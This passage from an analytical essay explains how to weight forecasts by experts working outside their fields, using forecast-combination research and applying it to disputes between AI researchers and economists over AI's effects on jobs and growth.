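This supports giving relevant training some weight, though it doesn't show how a chemist would have done. The survey compared people in relevant occupations with the public, and many of the statisticians in the expert group had probably never worked on an epidemic. If experts with relevant jobs needed much wider ranges than they gave, an outsider like Levitt had no basis for predicting an exact date and a ceiling on deaths.

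### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Newspapers and politicians repeated the number for years, often treating it as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

1. They took official US descriptions of 702 occupations, which rate the skills each one requires.
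2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations as automatable or not. The question was whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks if enough data were available.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labels, using nine skills that they thought machines would find difficult, such as originality, persuasion and working with the hands.
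4. The model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. They counted those above 70% as high risk and added up the people employed in them.

The probabilities are estimates of how the researchers would have labelled the other 632 occupations, not the chances that a worker will lose a job. Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what technology could do, "perhaps" over a decade or two, and had not tried to predict how many jobs would be lost. Their calculation left out wages, regulation and public acceptance.

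American payroll employment grew by roughly a sixth, from about 136 million in late 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The number of accountants and auditors, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of automation, rose from under 1.3 million in 2012 to almost 1.6 million in 2024. The number of telemarketers, at 99%, did fall steeply. In 2022 the economist Michael Handel, writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, looked at occupations often described as threatened by automation and found little sign that job losses had sped up.

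Total employment is a crude test, because workers who lose jobs to machines often find others. A fairer criticism is that the researchers labelled whole occupations. Accountants spend part of their time on calculations that software does easily, and the rest advising clients and judging doubtful cases. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers reported and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. They assumed about the same capabilities, so most of the difference between the estimates came from how they described the work.

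The labels also held up poorly on technical questions, which were within the researchers' expertise. The model gave software developers about a 4% probability of being automated, writers a little under 4%, and truck drivers 79%. Language models then learned to write prose and code before trucks could drive themselves on most roads. Experts who know a technology well can still be wrong about which tasks it will learn first.

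The estimate covers 2013 to 2033, so some years remain. AI systems may yet do most of the work in many of the occupations on the list, but, as with radiologists, that alone wouldn't determine how many jobs are lost.

### Cases where the outsider was right

In all four cases, the forecasters did better on what could physically happen than on prices, substitution, human behavior or dates. The natural scientists raised a valid concern about tipping points, and Levitt read the early Chinese data correctly. Ehrlich was right that the world would use far more metal. In 1945, atomic physicists expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb within a few years, much sooner than the American general in charge of the bomb project did.

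Outsiders have also corrected a field's experts when the mistake was about physics. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. Most infection-control doctors thought the virus traveled in droplets that soon fell to the ground, and they assumed only particles smaller than five micrometers could float. Engineers and physicists who study aerosols knew that much larger particles can stay in the air and be inhaled. In July, 239 scientists publicly supported an appeal to health authorities to take this seriously, and by the following spring the WHO was telling the public that people could catch the virus by breathing it in from across a room.

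These scientists were outsiders to medicine, but their argument was about how particles move. That was within their field, and they had measured it. They had no special insight into whether people would wear masks or open windows.

The physicist Luis Alvarez worked outside his field when he studied the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980 he and his son Walter, a geologist, reported that a thin layer of clay from that time contained far too much iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid had struck. Many paleontologists resisted, but in the early 1990s geologists identified a crater of the right age in Mexico. Alvarez had a measurement that the paleontologists lacked, and he had worked on it with Walter and two nuclear chemists.

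People remember these cases because the outsiders were right, just as they remember the blunders because the experts were wrong. Dozens of physicists may have had mistaken theories about dinosaurs for each one who, like Alvarez, was right, but nobody has counted them. When an outsider contradicts a field, readers should therefore look for a new measurement or a physical mechanism that the field has overlooked. Alvarez and the aerosol scientists each had one, while Levitt had only a curve that had worked once.

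## Turning the evidence into a weight

Most outsiders have neither a measurement that the field lacks, as Alvarez did, nor a record bad enough to justify ignoring them, so the reader has to choose how much weight to give their forecasts. Statisticians and psychologists have studied this choice since the 1960s, mostly with forecasts of economic figures. They usually advise starting with equal weights for all forecasters and changing them only for a reason one can measure or at least defend.

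### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) conclude from five decades of research that simple averages are hard to beat. They describe how Francis Galton collected 787 people's guesses of the weight of an ox at a livestock show in 1906. The middle guess was within nine pounds of the truth. In M4, a large forecasting competition, a plain average of several methods came third on yearly data.

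A forecaster who has been more accurate ought to count for more, and statisticians have had a formula for the best weights since 1969. Yet weights calculated from past errors often do worse than a plain average, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, offers a simple explanation. The formula requires knowing how accurate each forecaster is and how much their errors overlap, and people can only estimate both from past forecasts. Mistakes in those estimates add error to the pooled forecast, often more than the better weights remove. Equal weights are rarely the best possible, but they avoid this error because nobody has to estimate them.

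The overlap between errors is especially hard to estimate. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works and reported that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and that ignoring the correlations was usually better.

Equal weights may look somewhat better than they are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the usual statistical tests can miss real differences between weighting methods because ordinary variation in the underlying forecasts hides them. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that a correction makes calculated weights competitive with equal weights again. But calculating weights requires a long series of past forecasts, such as quarterly forecasts of economic growth, and hardly any physicist has made such a series about war.

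A plain average also depends on which forecasts go into it, and Wang and colleagues note that inaccurate ones can make it worse. Equal weighting is therefore a rule for people whose forecasts have already been judged worth including. For an out-of-field expert, deciding whether to include the forecast at all is often harder than deciding how much weight to give it.

### Averaging only the best judges

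A compromise is to rank forecasters and average only the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) tested this in *The wisdom of select crowds*, using simulations and 90 existing data sets. They found that averaging the answers of five knowledgeable judges was very accurate in a wide range of settings. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small, elite crowds beat larger ones, both in prediction markets and when researchers pooled people's forecasts.

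Relying on the single best forecaster is riskier. People can often tell who the better judges are, but they seldom pick out the best one. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an earlier draft by Mannes and colleagues, gives the example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters of the US economy in the second half of 2005. For the next six months, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd.

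Many people also misunderstand what averaging does. The draft describes a survey of 96 adults about five imaginary forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Sixty-seven of the adults said the average of the five forecasts would be off by 30. It would usually be off by less, because the errors partly cancel.

The reader's own opinion needs the same caution. In experiments, people who receive someone else's estimate typically move only about 30% of the way towards it, even when moving halfway would be more accurate, and they tend to overrate their own expertise. A reader who gives the physics laureate a low weight should therefore check that they are comparing the laureate with good specialists or a base rate, not just with their own first guess.

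### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method in the 1980s that sets weights by testing experts. In his *classical model*, experts answer the client's questions and roughly ten test questions from the same field. The researchers know the test answers or will soon find out. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

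Each expert gives a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the truth. The model then scores the experts on two things.

- *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If seven of an expert's ten ranges miss the truth, that probability is about 1 in 110,000.
- *Information* is higher when the ranges are narrower, since a range from zero to a million is safe but useless.

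Multiplying the two scores gives the weight. Experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get a weight of 0, however distinguished they are.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the classical model. In *Expert Elicitation*, they report that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate. They calculated weights from about 80% of each study's test questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted combination did better in 42. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and the equally weighted combination was slightly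 better calibrated.

Cooke invented the method he was testing, and in an early check of 14 studies, Robert Clemen found that it beat equal weights in only nine, which could easily be chance. The later record is much stronger, and Cooke has published the data. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. Members of the real panels differed far more in ability than members of the shuffled ones, so some experts really are better than others at answering these questions.

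Nearly all of these people were experts answering questions in their own field, so the studies don't show how much weight an outsider deserves. But the method applies to outsiders too. A physicist's credentials might get them onto a panel about war, but their weight would depend on their answers to test questions about war, not on those credentials.

### Weights from a forecaster's contribution

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, weight forecasters by their contribution to the crowd's score on past questions. A forecaster's contribution is the crowd's score with that person included minus its score without them. Forecasters who made the crowd worse get a weight of 0, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

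They tried this on a website where volunteers forecast current events. Of 1,233 volunteers, 420 had answered at least ten questions, and 220 of those had made the crowd's forecast more accurate. Weighting those 220 by how much they had improved it closed about 28% of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect one. Weighting all 420 by their own past accuracy did worse than the plain average.

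Forecasters usually make similar forecasts, so most of them score well on an easy question and badly on a surprising one. A forecaster's own score therefore depends heavily on which questions they answered, and these volunteers chose their questions. A forecaster's contribution is large only if they were right when the crowd was wrong. Contribution is the right test for an outsider, because a physicist who repeats what political scientists already say doesn't improve their forecast, even when the physicist is accurate.

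Budescu and Chen also looked at professionals who forecast inflation and economic growth for the European Central Bank. Only 27% of them improved the crowd's forecasts of both, while 41% improved one but not the other. If skill often fails to carry over from inflation to growth within one profession, a reader should not assume that it carries over from physics to war. For growth, neither the contribution weights nor the plain average beat giving every outcome the same probability, because weighting can't add knowledge that the forecasters don't have.

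### A rule for two forecasters

Most readers have no test scores and only two numbers to combine, one from specialists and one from an outsider. The formula from 1969, by the statisticians J. M. Bates and Clive Granger, covers this case. It needs three quantities:

- s1, the outsider's typical error
- s2, the insider's typical error
- r, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together

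Suppose neither forecaster is biased, so that each is too high as often as too low. If the outsider gets weight w1, the insider gets 1 − w1, and the average squared error of the pooled forecast is:

w1²·s1² + (1 − w1)²·s2² + 2·w1·(1 − w1)·r·s1·s2

The best weight is the one that makes this as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to w1 to zero and solving gives:

w1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2·r·s1·s2)

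Suppose the outsider's typical error is twice the insider's, so s1 = 2 and s2 = 1. The outsider's weight, w1, is 0.2 if their errors are independent, 0.125 if r = 0.25, and zero if r = 0.5. If the specialists forecast 20% and the laureate forecasts 60%, the pooled forecasts in these three cases are 28%, 25% and 20%.

The weight reaches zero when r equals the insider's error divided by the outsider's. This happens when the outsider knows only part of what the insider knows, so the outsider's forecast is in effect the insider's plus extra mistakes. If r is higher, the formula gives a negative weight, which means moving away from the outsider's number. Nobody can estimate r well enough to justify that, so it is safer to stop at zero.

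The table gives the outsider's weight for other values.

| Outsider's error compared with the insider's | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 times | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 times | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 times | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The error sizes can come from scored forecasts, since the square root of a Brier score is a typical error. In Tetlock's long-range study, the non-specialists' typical error was about 1.3 times the specialists' on nuclear weapons and almost equal to it on borders. But an unexpected war or test explosion surprises specialists and non-specialists alike, so their errors on such questions overlap a lot. For a well-informed outsider on a political question, this points to the middle rows and the right-hand columns, with weights from 0 to about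 0.3.

### When an outsider is worth more than another insider

Specialists read the same journals, go to the same conferences and often learn from the same few teachers, so their errors are correlated and adding more specialists soon helps very little. If ten specialists each have a typical error of 1 and any two have errors with a correlation of 0.8, the average squared error of their pooled forecast is 0.82, compared with 1 for a single specialist. An eleventh specialist would barely reduce the pooled error. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones. These ten specialists are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

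Adding an outsider whose typical error is 2, but whose errors are independent of the specialists', lowers the average squared error from 0.82 to 0.68. The best weights are 0.17 for the outsider and 0.08 for each specialist, so the outsider gets about twice the weight of any one specialist despite being half as accurate.

An outsider should get extra weight for independence only if they have information the specialists don't. A physicist who has measured how well a missile evades radar has such information, but one who has followed the dispute in the newspapers probably doesn't. A reader should be able to say what the information is before adding the weight.

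### Averaging probabilities or odds

Readers can apply their chosen weights in more than one way. The simplest is to average the probabilities. Another is to take the geometric mean of the *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. With equal weights, the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. The table shows how much the choice of method can change the combined forecast.

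| Two forecasts, equally weighted | Averaging probabilities | Pooling odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 40% | 38% |
| 1% and 60% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.1% and 20% | 10% | 1.6% |

Averaging probabilities and pooling odds usually give similar answers between about 10% and 90%. For rare events they can differ widely, because the larger forecast dominates an average of probabilities. Pooling odds has the opposite weakness, since a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0% whatever the others are.

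Some people take the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds, which can give inconsistent results. Colson and Cooke give the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have a geometric mean of about 0.1. The probabilities that the event will not happen are 0.99 and 0.01, so their geometric mean is also about 0.1, but the two results should add up to 1. Pooling odds avoids this problem and gives 0.5.

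Which method is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. Tetlock and colleagues argue that if forecasters have the same information but make random mistakes, a simple average is enough. If each one knows something different, the pooled forecast should sometimes be more extreme than any individual forecast. Suppose the base rate for a war is 20%, and two forecasters have each found separate evidence that raises it to 40%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.67. Together they raise the odds from 0.25 to 1.78, a probability of 64%, while both methods in the table would give 40%. This is why the Good Judgment Project pushed its pooled forecasts towards 0 or 1. If both forecasters had found the same evidence, though, 64% would be much too high.

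Averaging an outsider's and a specialist's probabilities is a reasonable default when neither is very small. When one is below a few percent, it is better to calculate and report both versions.

### What a credential does not show

A credential doesn't show how an expert formed an opinion or how that opinion reached the reader. People who choose to study a danger often thought it was serious before they knew much about it, so their agreement partly reflects who entered the field. This is a concern with any field devoted to a possible disaster, including AI risk. It helps to look for people who came to the subject for another reason, or who changed their minds after studying it.

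Surveys also filter opinions by who replies. Suppose 300 of 1,000 experts think a disaster is 40% likely and the other 700 think it is 5% likely, so the average is 15.5%. If 30% of the worried experts answer the survey and only 10% of the others do, the average among the replies is almost 25%. Readers can't detect this bias from the experts' qualifications, however good those are. News coverage filters even more heavily, since reporters interview the laureate who says 60% and not the five who say 15%.

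Scored records can also mislead, because a forecaster who picks only easy questions can have an excellent Brier score. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, noted that the intelligence analysts in the IARPA comparison chose which questions to answer.

It also matters who gains from the forecast. An expert may have a company, a book or a research grant that depends on people believing it. Less obviously, someone with little reputation to lose may gain from being bold, and Budescu and Chen cite research showing that weaker stock analysts tend to make bolder predictions. But having an interest doesn't prove that someone is biased, and the nuclear specialists in Tetlock's long-range study are an example.

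When the direction of a likely bias is clear, the natural correction is to move the forecast the other way before pooling it. When the direction is unclear, the reader can treat the possible bias as extra error. Squared errors add up, so an outsider with a typical error of 1.5 and a possible bias of the same size has a total error of about 2.1. If the errors are independent, this cuts the outsider's weight from 0.31 to 0.18. An expert who forecasts against their own interest, such as an engineer who doubts their own company's product, needs no such cut.

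### Argument against authority

Some experts give reasons as well as a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, argued in a 2007 essay that "argument screens off authority". He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, a listener should believe the geologist. If both give full and equally good technical arguments, and the references check out, it should hardly matter who is speaking.

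He reasons that the truth about rocks affects which arguments are good, and good arguments affect what the geologist believes. The geologist's belief is evidence about rocks only because it is a sign that a good argument exists. Once the listener has the argument and can judge it, the geologist's belief adds no further evidence.

Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. A real authority is more likely to know about evidence against the claim, and may use experience to judge a step in the argument that a listener can't. Both reasons favor specialists. A prize-winning physicist who argues that a border dispute will lead to war is unlikely to know the counterevidence that a historian of the region would raise, so the prize adds almost nothing to the argument.

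The principle fails when the reader can't assess the argument. If a sound proof and a clever mistake would look the same to the reader, the argument is little evidence either way. The reader then has to rely on authority, but it should be the authority of people who can check the argument. It helps to know whether specialists who have heard the physicist's reasons changed their minds and, if not, how they replied. If no specialist has examined the argument, the reader has reason to look for one who will.

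Readers who can't judge a whole argument can often check parts of it, such as whether a missile has flown or how often similar disputes have led to war. An expert who gives only a number, or whose reasons are too vague to check, should get no more weight than the scored evidence supports.

### The laureate's forecast, step by step

In the war example, accepting the laureate's estimate for the missile raised the forecast from 20% to 34%. The laureate is an outsider on the rest of the gap, from 34% to 60%. If the laureate's typical error there is 1.5 times the specialists' and r is 0.5, the table gives a weight of 0.14. Moving the forecast 14% of the way across that gap brings it to about 38%.

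If the laureate is selling a book about the coming war, the reader might cut the weight to 0 and stay at 34%. The choice between 0 and 0.14 changes the forecast by only four points, while accepting the missile estimate changed it by 14. Working out which part of a forecast lies inside the expert's field will often matter more than the exact weight on the rest.

### Common mistakes

A reader can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the reader thinks the chance of war is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and would let the laureate's bare opinion double the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. The laureate then explains the reasoning, and the reader finds it strong enough by itself to double the original odds. If the opinion rests on that reasoning, the answer is still 33%. Doubling once for the prize and again for the argument wrongly gives 50%. Readers make the same mistake when they meet one argument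 in an interview, a book and an open letter, and adjust their forecast a little each time.

Treating ten people from one community as ten independent sources can do more damage. Suppose ten physicists all say 60%, each with a typical error twice that of the specialist who says 20%. If the physicists' errors were independent, their average should get a weight of 0.71, and the pooled forecast would be 49%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average should get a weight of 0.23, and the pooled forecast is 29%. At the same correlation, an open letter with 1,000 signatures should get hardly more weight than the ten physicists. Before counting signatures, a reader should ask how many of the signatories worked out their own forecasts.

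Precise weights calculated from a few scored questions are mostly noise. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, so that the right weight for each is 0.5, and a reader sets the weights from their squared errors on ten questions. Even if their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each forecaster's weight will fall between about 0.2 and 0.8 in 95% of cases. With 100 questions each, the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6. For this reason, Budescu and Chen ignored anyone who had answered fewer than ten questions, but ten is still too few to set precise weights.

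Wang and colleagues describe a method that drops the weakest forecasters and then moves the remaining weights towards equality, which is sensible for rough judgements too. A reader who can't decide whether to give the laureate a weight of 0.1 or 0.25 can calculate the forecast with each, which gives 24% and 30%. If both forecasts lead to the same decision, the reader doesn't need to choose between the weights.

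## Weighing AI researchers' forecasts about the economy

Like a physics laureate who forecasts a war, an AI researcher who forecasts jobs and growth knows one part of the question well and has to guess at much of the rest.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In April 2026, Yann LeCun responded on X that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labor market. He told people to listen to economists on the subject and ignore Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun himself. According to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026), when someone pointed out that Amodei's remarks came from an old interview, LeCun replied that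 they were still wrong.

### Amodei's case

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts the usual economic account of earlier technologies. Machines took over part of the farm work, and farmers produced more by concentrating on the rest. Once machines did nearly all of it, people moved to factories and later to offices. He thinks AI could follow the same course but would "bet pretty strongly against it".

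Two of his reasons concern the technology itself. First, AI is changing faster than most people can retrain. In about two years, it went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers. Second, earlier machines left gaps for people to fill, such as loading the raw material, but AI companies look for the gaps in their models and train the next model to close them, often within months.

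His other reasons concern workers. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar abilities, so someone who loses one can usually move to another, but AI may disrupt all three at once and also be good at any new jobs that appear. He also thinks AI is surpassing people in order of general ability, starting with the least able, so it may displace people who can't recover by learning a different skill.

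Amodei's credentials cover his claims about AI. Whether displaced graduates would find comparable work depends on how employers create jobs and how people move between them, which labor economists study. Amodei does have some evidence on adoption, because he talks to many companies that use AI, but companies that talk to Anthropic are probably keener on AI than those that don't. He says he allowed up to five years for the job losses because adoption is slow, although he expects AI to be capable of most jobs much sooner.

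The forecast is also hard to score. Amodei said in the interview that the jobs "could" disappear, and in the essay he described them as "disrupted", which may mean only that the work changes. He gave no probability, and the five years end in May 2030, so nobody can yet say he was wrong.

LeCun suspects that company heads exaggerate because they profit when people think their products are powerful. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that he warns of mass unemployment so that policymakers and companies have the best chance to adapt. Such warnings may impress investors, but they also invite regulation, and his January essay supports higher taxes that could fall on AI companies. The possible bias therefore makes his forecast less reliable, and it is unclear whether to adjust it up or down.

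### LeCun's case

In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, LeCun calls the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He says new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains, and that AI researchers have a long record of expecting human-level machines too soon. He also sees nothing qualitatively different between AI and earlier technological revolutions.

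By his own rule, that last forecast deserves no more weight than Amodei's. His advice to consult economists can still be right, since it is a judgement about who has studied the question. Economists also argue for the 15-year delay, and that argument deserves as much weight as their evidence supports.

LeCun also said in the interview that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning". That claim was within his field, but it looked wrong after AI systems proved major mathematical theorems later in 2026. LeCun and Amodei both know AI well but disagree about the part of the question their expertise covers, so a reader needs the combined view of many AI researchers on that part rather than the view of whichever famous one is in the news.

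### Whether economists misjudge AI

A weakness of LeCun's advice is that economists who forecast the effects of AI must also make assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and those assumptions may be wrong or out of date.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. His figure is low partly because he concluded that AI could not yet reliably automate many of the tasks it might affect. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used estimates of what GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do with additional software, and got 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much. At the high end, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek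 reviewed models in which AI automates research as well as production, and growth keeps accelerating.

These economists disagree more about which AI they have in mind than about how economies work. Similarly, Nordhaus's early climate estimates combined sound economics with a mistaken reading of the climate science. Before relying on an economist's estimate, a reader should find out which AI it is based on and whether better systems already exist.

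If economists in general underrated AI, they should give lower odds of fast progress than people who work on it. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from both groups, so it is possible to check this.

### What the two groups forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 were policy researchers, so the group is not a sample of AI scientists. The survey took about eight hours, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

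Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by 2030:

- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate*: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- *Rapid*: AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

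A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Participants then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes based on everything they believed, and again assuming each scenario.

Economists gave the slow scenario 38.6% on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. In the table comparing the groups, growth is the annual rate from 2045 to 2049, and labor force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

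| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, gives the combined chances in the second column. Economists and AI experts were one point apart, so this survey doesn't support the claim that economists take AI less seriously than AI experts do, though both groups may have been wrong.

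They did differ about the consequences of rapid progress. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one growing at 5.3% doubles in 13 to 14. But even the AI experts forecast far less than the 30% growth that some writers think possible.

When the economists explained in writing why strong AI might change the economy slowly, they most often cited the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Yet their growth forecast for 2025 to 2029 was 2.5%, higher than most of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Eight of those were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

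The groups' forecasts were closer on jobs. Economists expected labor force participation in 2050 to be 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. The difference is about 11 million people at today's population, a large loss, though it would be spread over 25 years. Economists expected 6% unemployment in 2030 if progress was rapid. AI experts expected 8% in 2050, which is below Amodei's range of 10% to 20%. Amodei's forecast is therefore unusual among people who work on AI, as well as among economists.

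Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) finished the survey, and the researchers excluded some of those. Only two of the economists came from the group chosen for their fame, such as Nobel laureates. The survey also showed past values of each quantity, and Karger and colleagues admit this may have kept forecasts too close to those values.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the dispute over AI's economic impact is "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people who agreed on how capable AI would become would largely agree on its economic effects.

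Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring how much of the total variance in the economists' forecasts came from each of four sources. The economists had given low, middle and high estimates for several outcomes, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, then pooled the curves to calculate the shares shown in the table.

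| Source of the spread | Growth around 2030 | Growth around 2050 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

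Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario (the second row) explains around 50 times as much of the spread in 2030 growth forecasts as the last row does. If Cunningham were right about these economists, the last row would be larger than the second.

Suppose one economist gives rapid AI progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. If both think it would raise growth by one percentage point, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. But two economists who both assume rapid progress can easily differ by 1.5 points. The middle half of actual economists' forecasts for growth around 2030 under that scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

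When two people both assume rapid progress, one may picture AI that barely meets the description and the other AI that goes far beyond it. The method counts the resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues discuss this weakness but think its effect is small, since people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming better software and worse robots.

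The rapid scenario has no upper limit, which seems a bigger problem than Karger and colleagues allow. Amodei writes about AI that is thousands of times more productive than people, which is well beyond beating people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme beliefs about AI. Their calculation shows what a group of economists disagree about, so Cunningham could still be right about the gap between economists and the heads of AI companies.

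The first row of the table matters for choosing weights because most of the spread came from economists' uncertainty about their own answers. Under rapid progress, the economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, which included the AI experts' forecast of 5.3%.

### Which disagreement moves the forecast more

A rough calculation shows how much each disagreement matters for growth. Suppose growth in the late 2040s will be 3.5% if AI progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise, with a 14% chance of rapid progress. Expected growth is then:

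0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.5 = 2.64%

Using the AI experts' 5.3% for the rapid case, instead of the economists' 3.5%, raises the combined forecast from 2.64% to 2.89%. Keeping the economists' 3.5% but doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% raises it to only 2.78%. These calculations use medians, not averages. They also use the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% for the case without rapid progress, although that forecast already allows for rapid progress. Correcting for this overlap changes the second increase from 0.14 to about 0.16 points, still less than the 0.25 points from using the AI experts' figure.

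Readers who think rapid progress is much more likely, say 50%, get a forecast of 3.0% from the economists' growth figures, 0.36 points above the starting forecast. Assuming 5.3% growth under rapid progress adds another 0.9 points. The more likely someone thinks rapid progress is, the more their forecast depends on how much it would raise growth, which is a question of economics. AI researchers who are sure that powerful systems are near therefore have the most reason to take economists' views into account.

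### A panel that compares professions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a survey that will show over time which experts forecast AI best. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the 339 experts it recruited by field: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Since June 2025, the experts have answered five or six questions in most months, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The questions have precise rules for deciding the outcome, so the institute can score the answers.

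The four professions gave nearly the same forecasts, contrary to the popular picture of skeptical economists and excited engineers. The institute compared pairs of professions 408 times and found a statistically significant difference in 32 cases, or 7.8%, where chance alone would produce about 5%.

The four groups may agree because they know roughly the same things about AI. Economists who agree to answer questions about AI every month probably follow it closely, and the panel's engineers read economic news. If so, their agreement may reflect one shared opinion.

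The panel's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow 2% from January 2025 to December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the forecasts ranged from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. These forecasts are far from the collapse that Amodei described, but they don't directly contradict his forecast, because total white-collar employment could hold up while entry-level jobs shrink.

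### Mathematics as an early test

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports experts' forecasts from August and September 2025 of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous problems that a mathematics institute selected in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more.

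It took a little over a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of half of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the one on quantum Yang–Mills theory. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026). The same month, AI helped solve a whole problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

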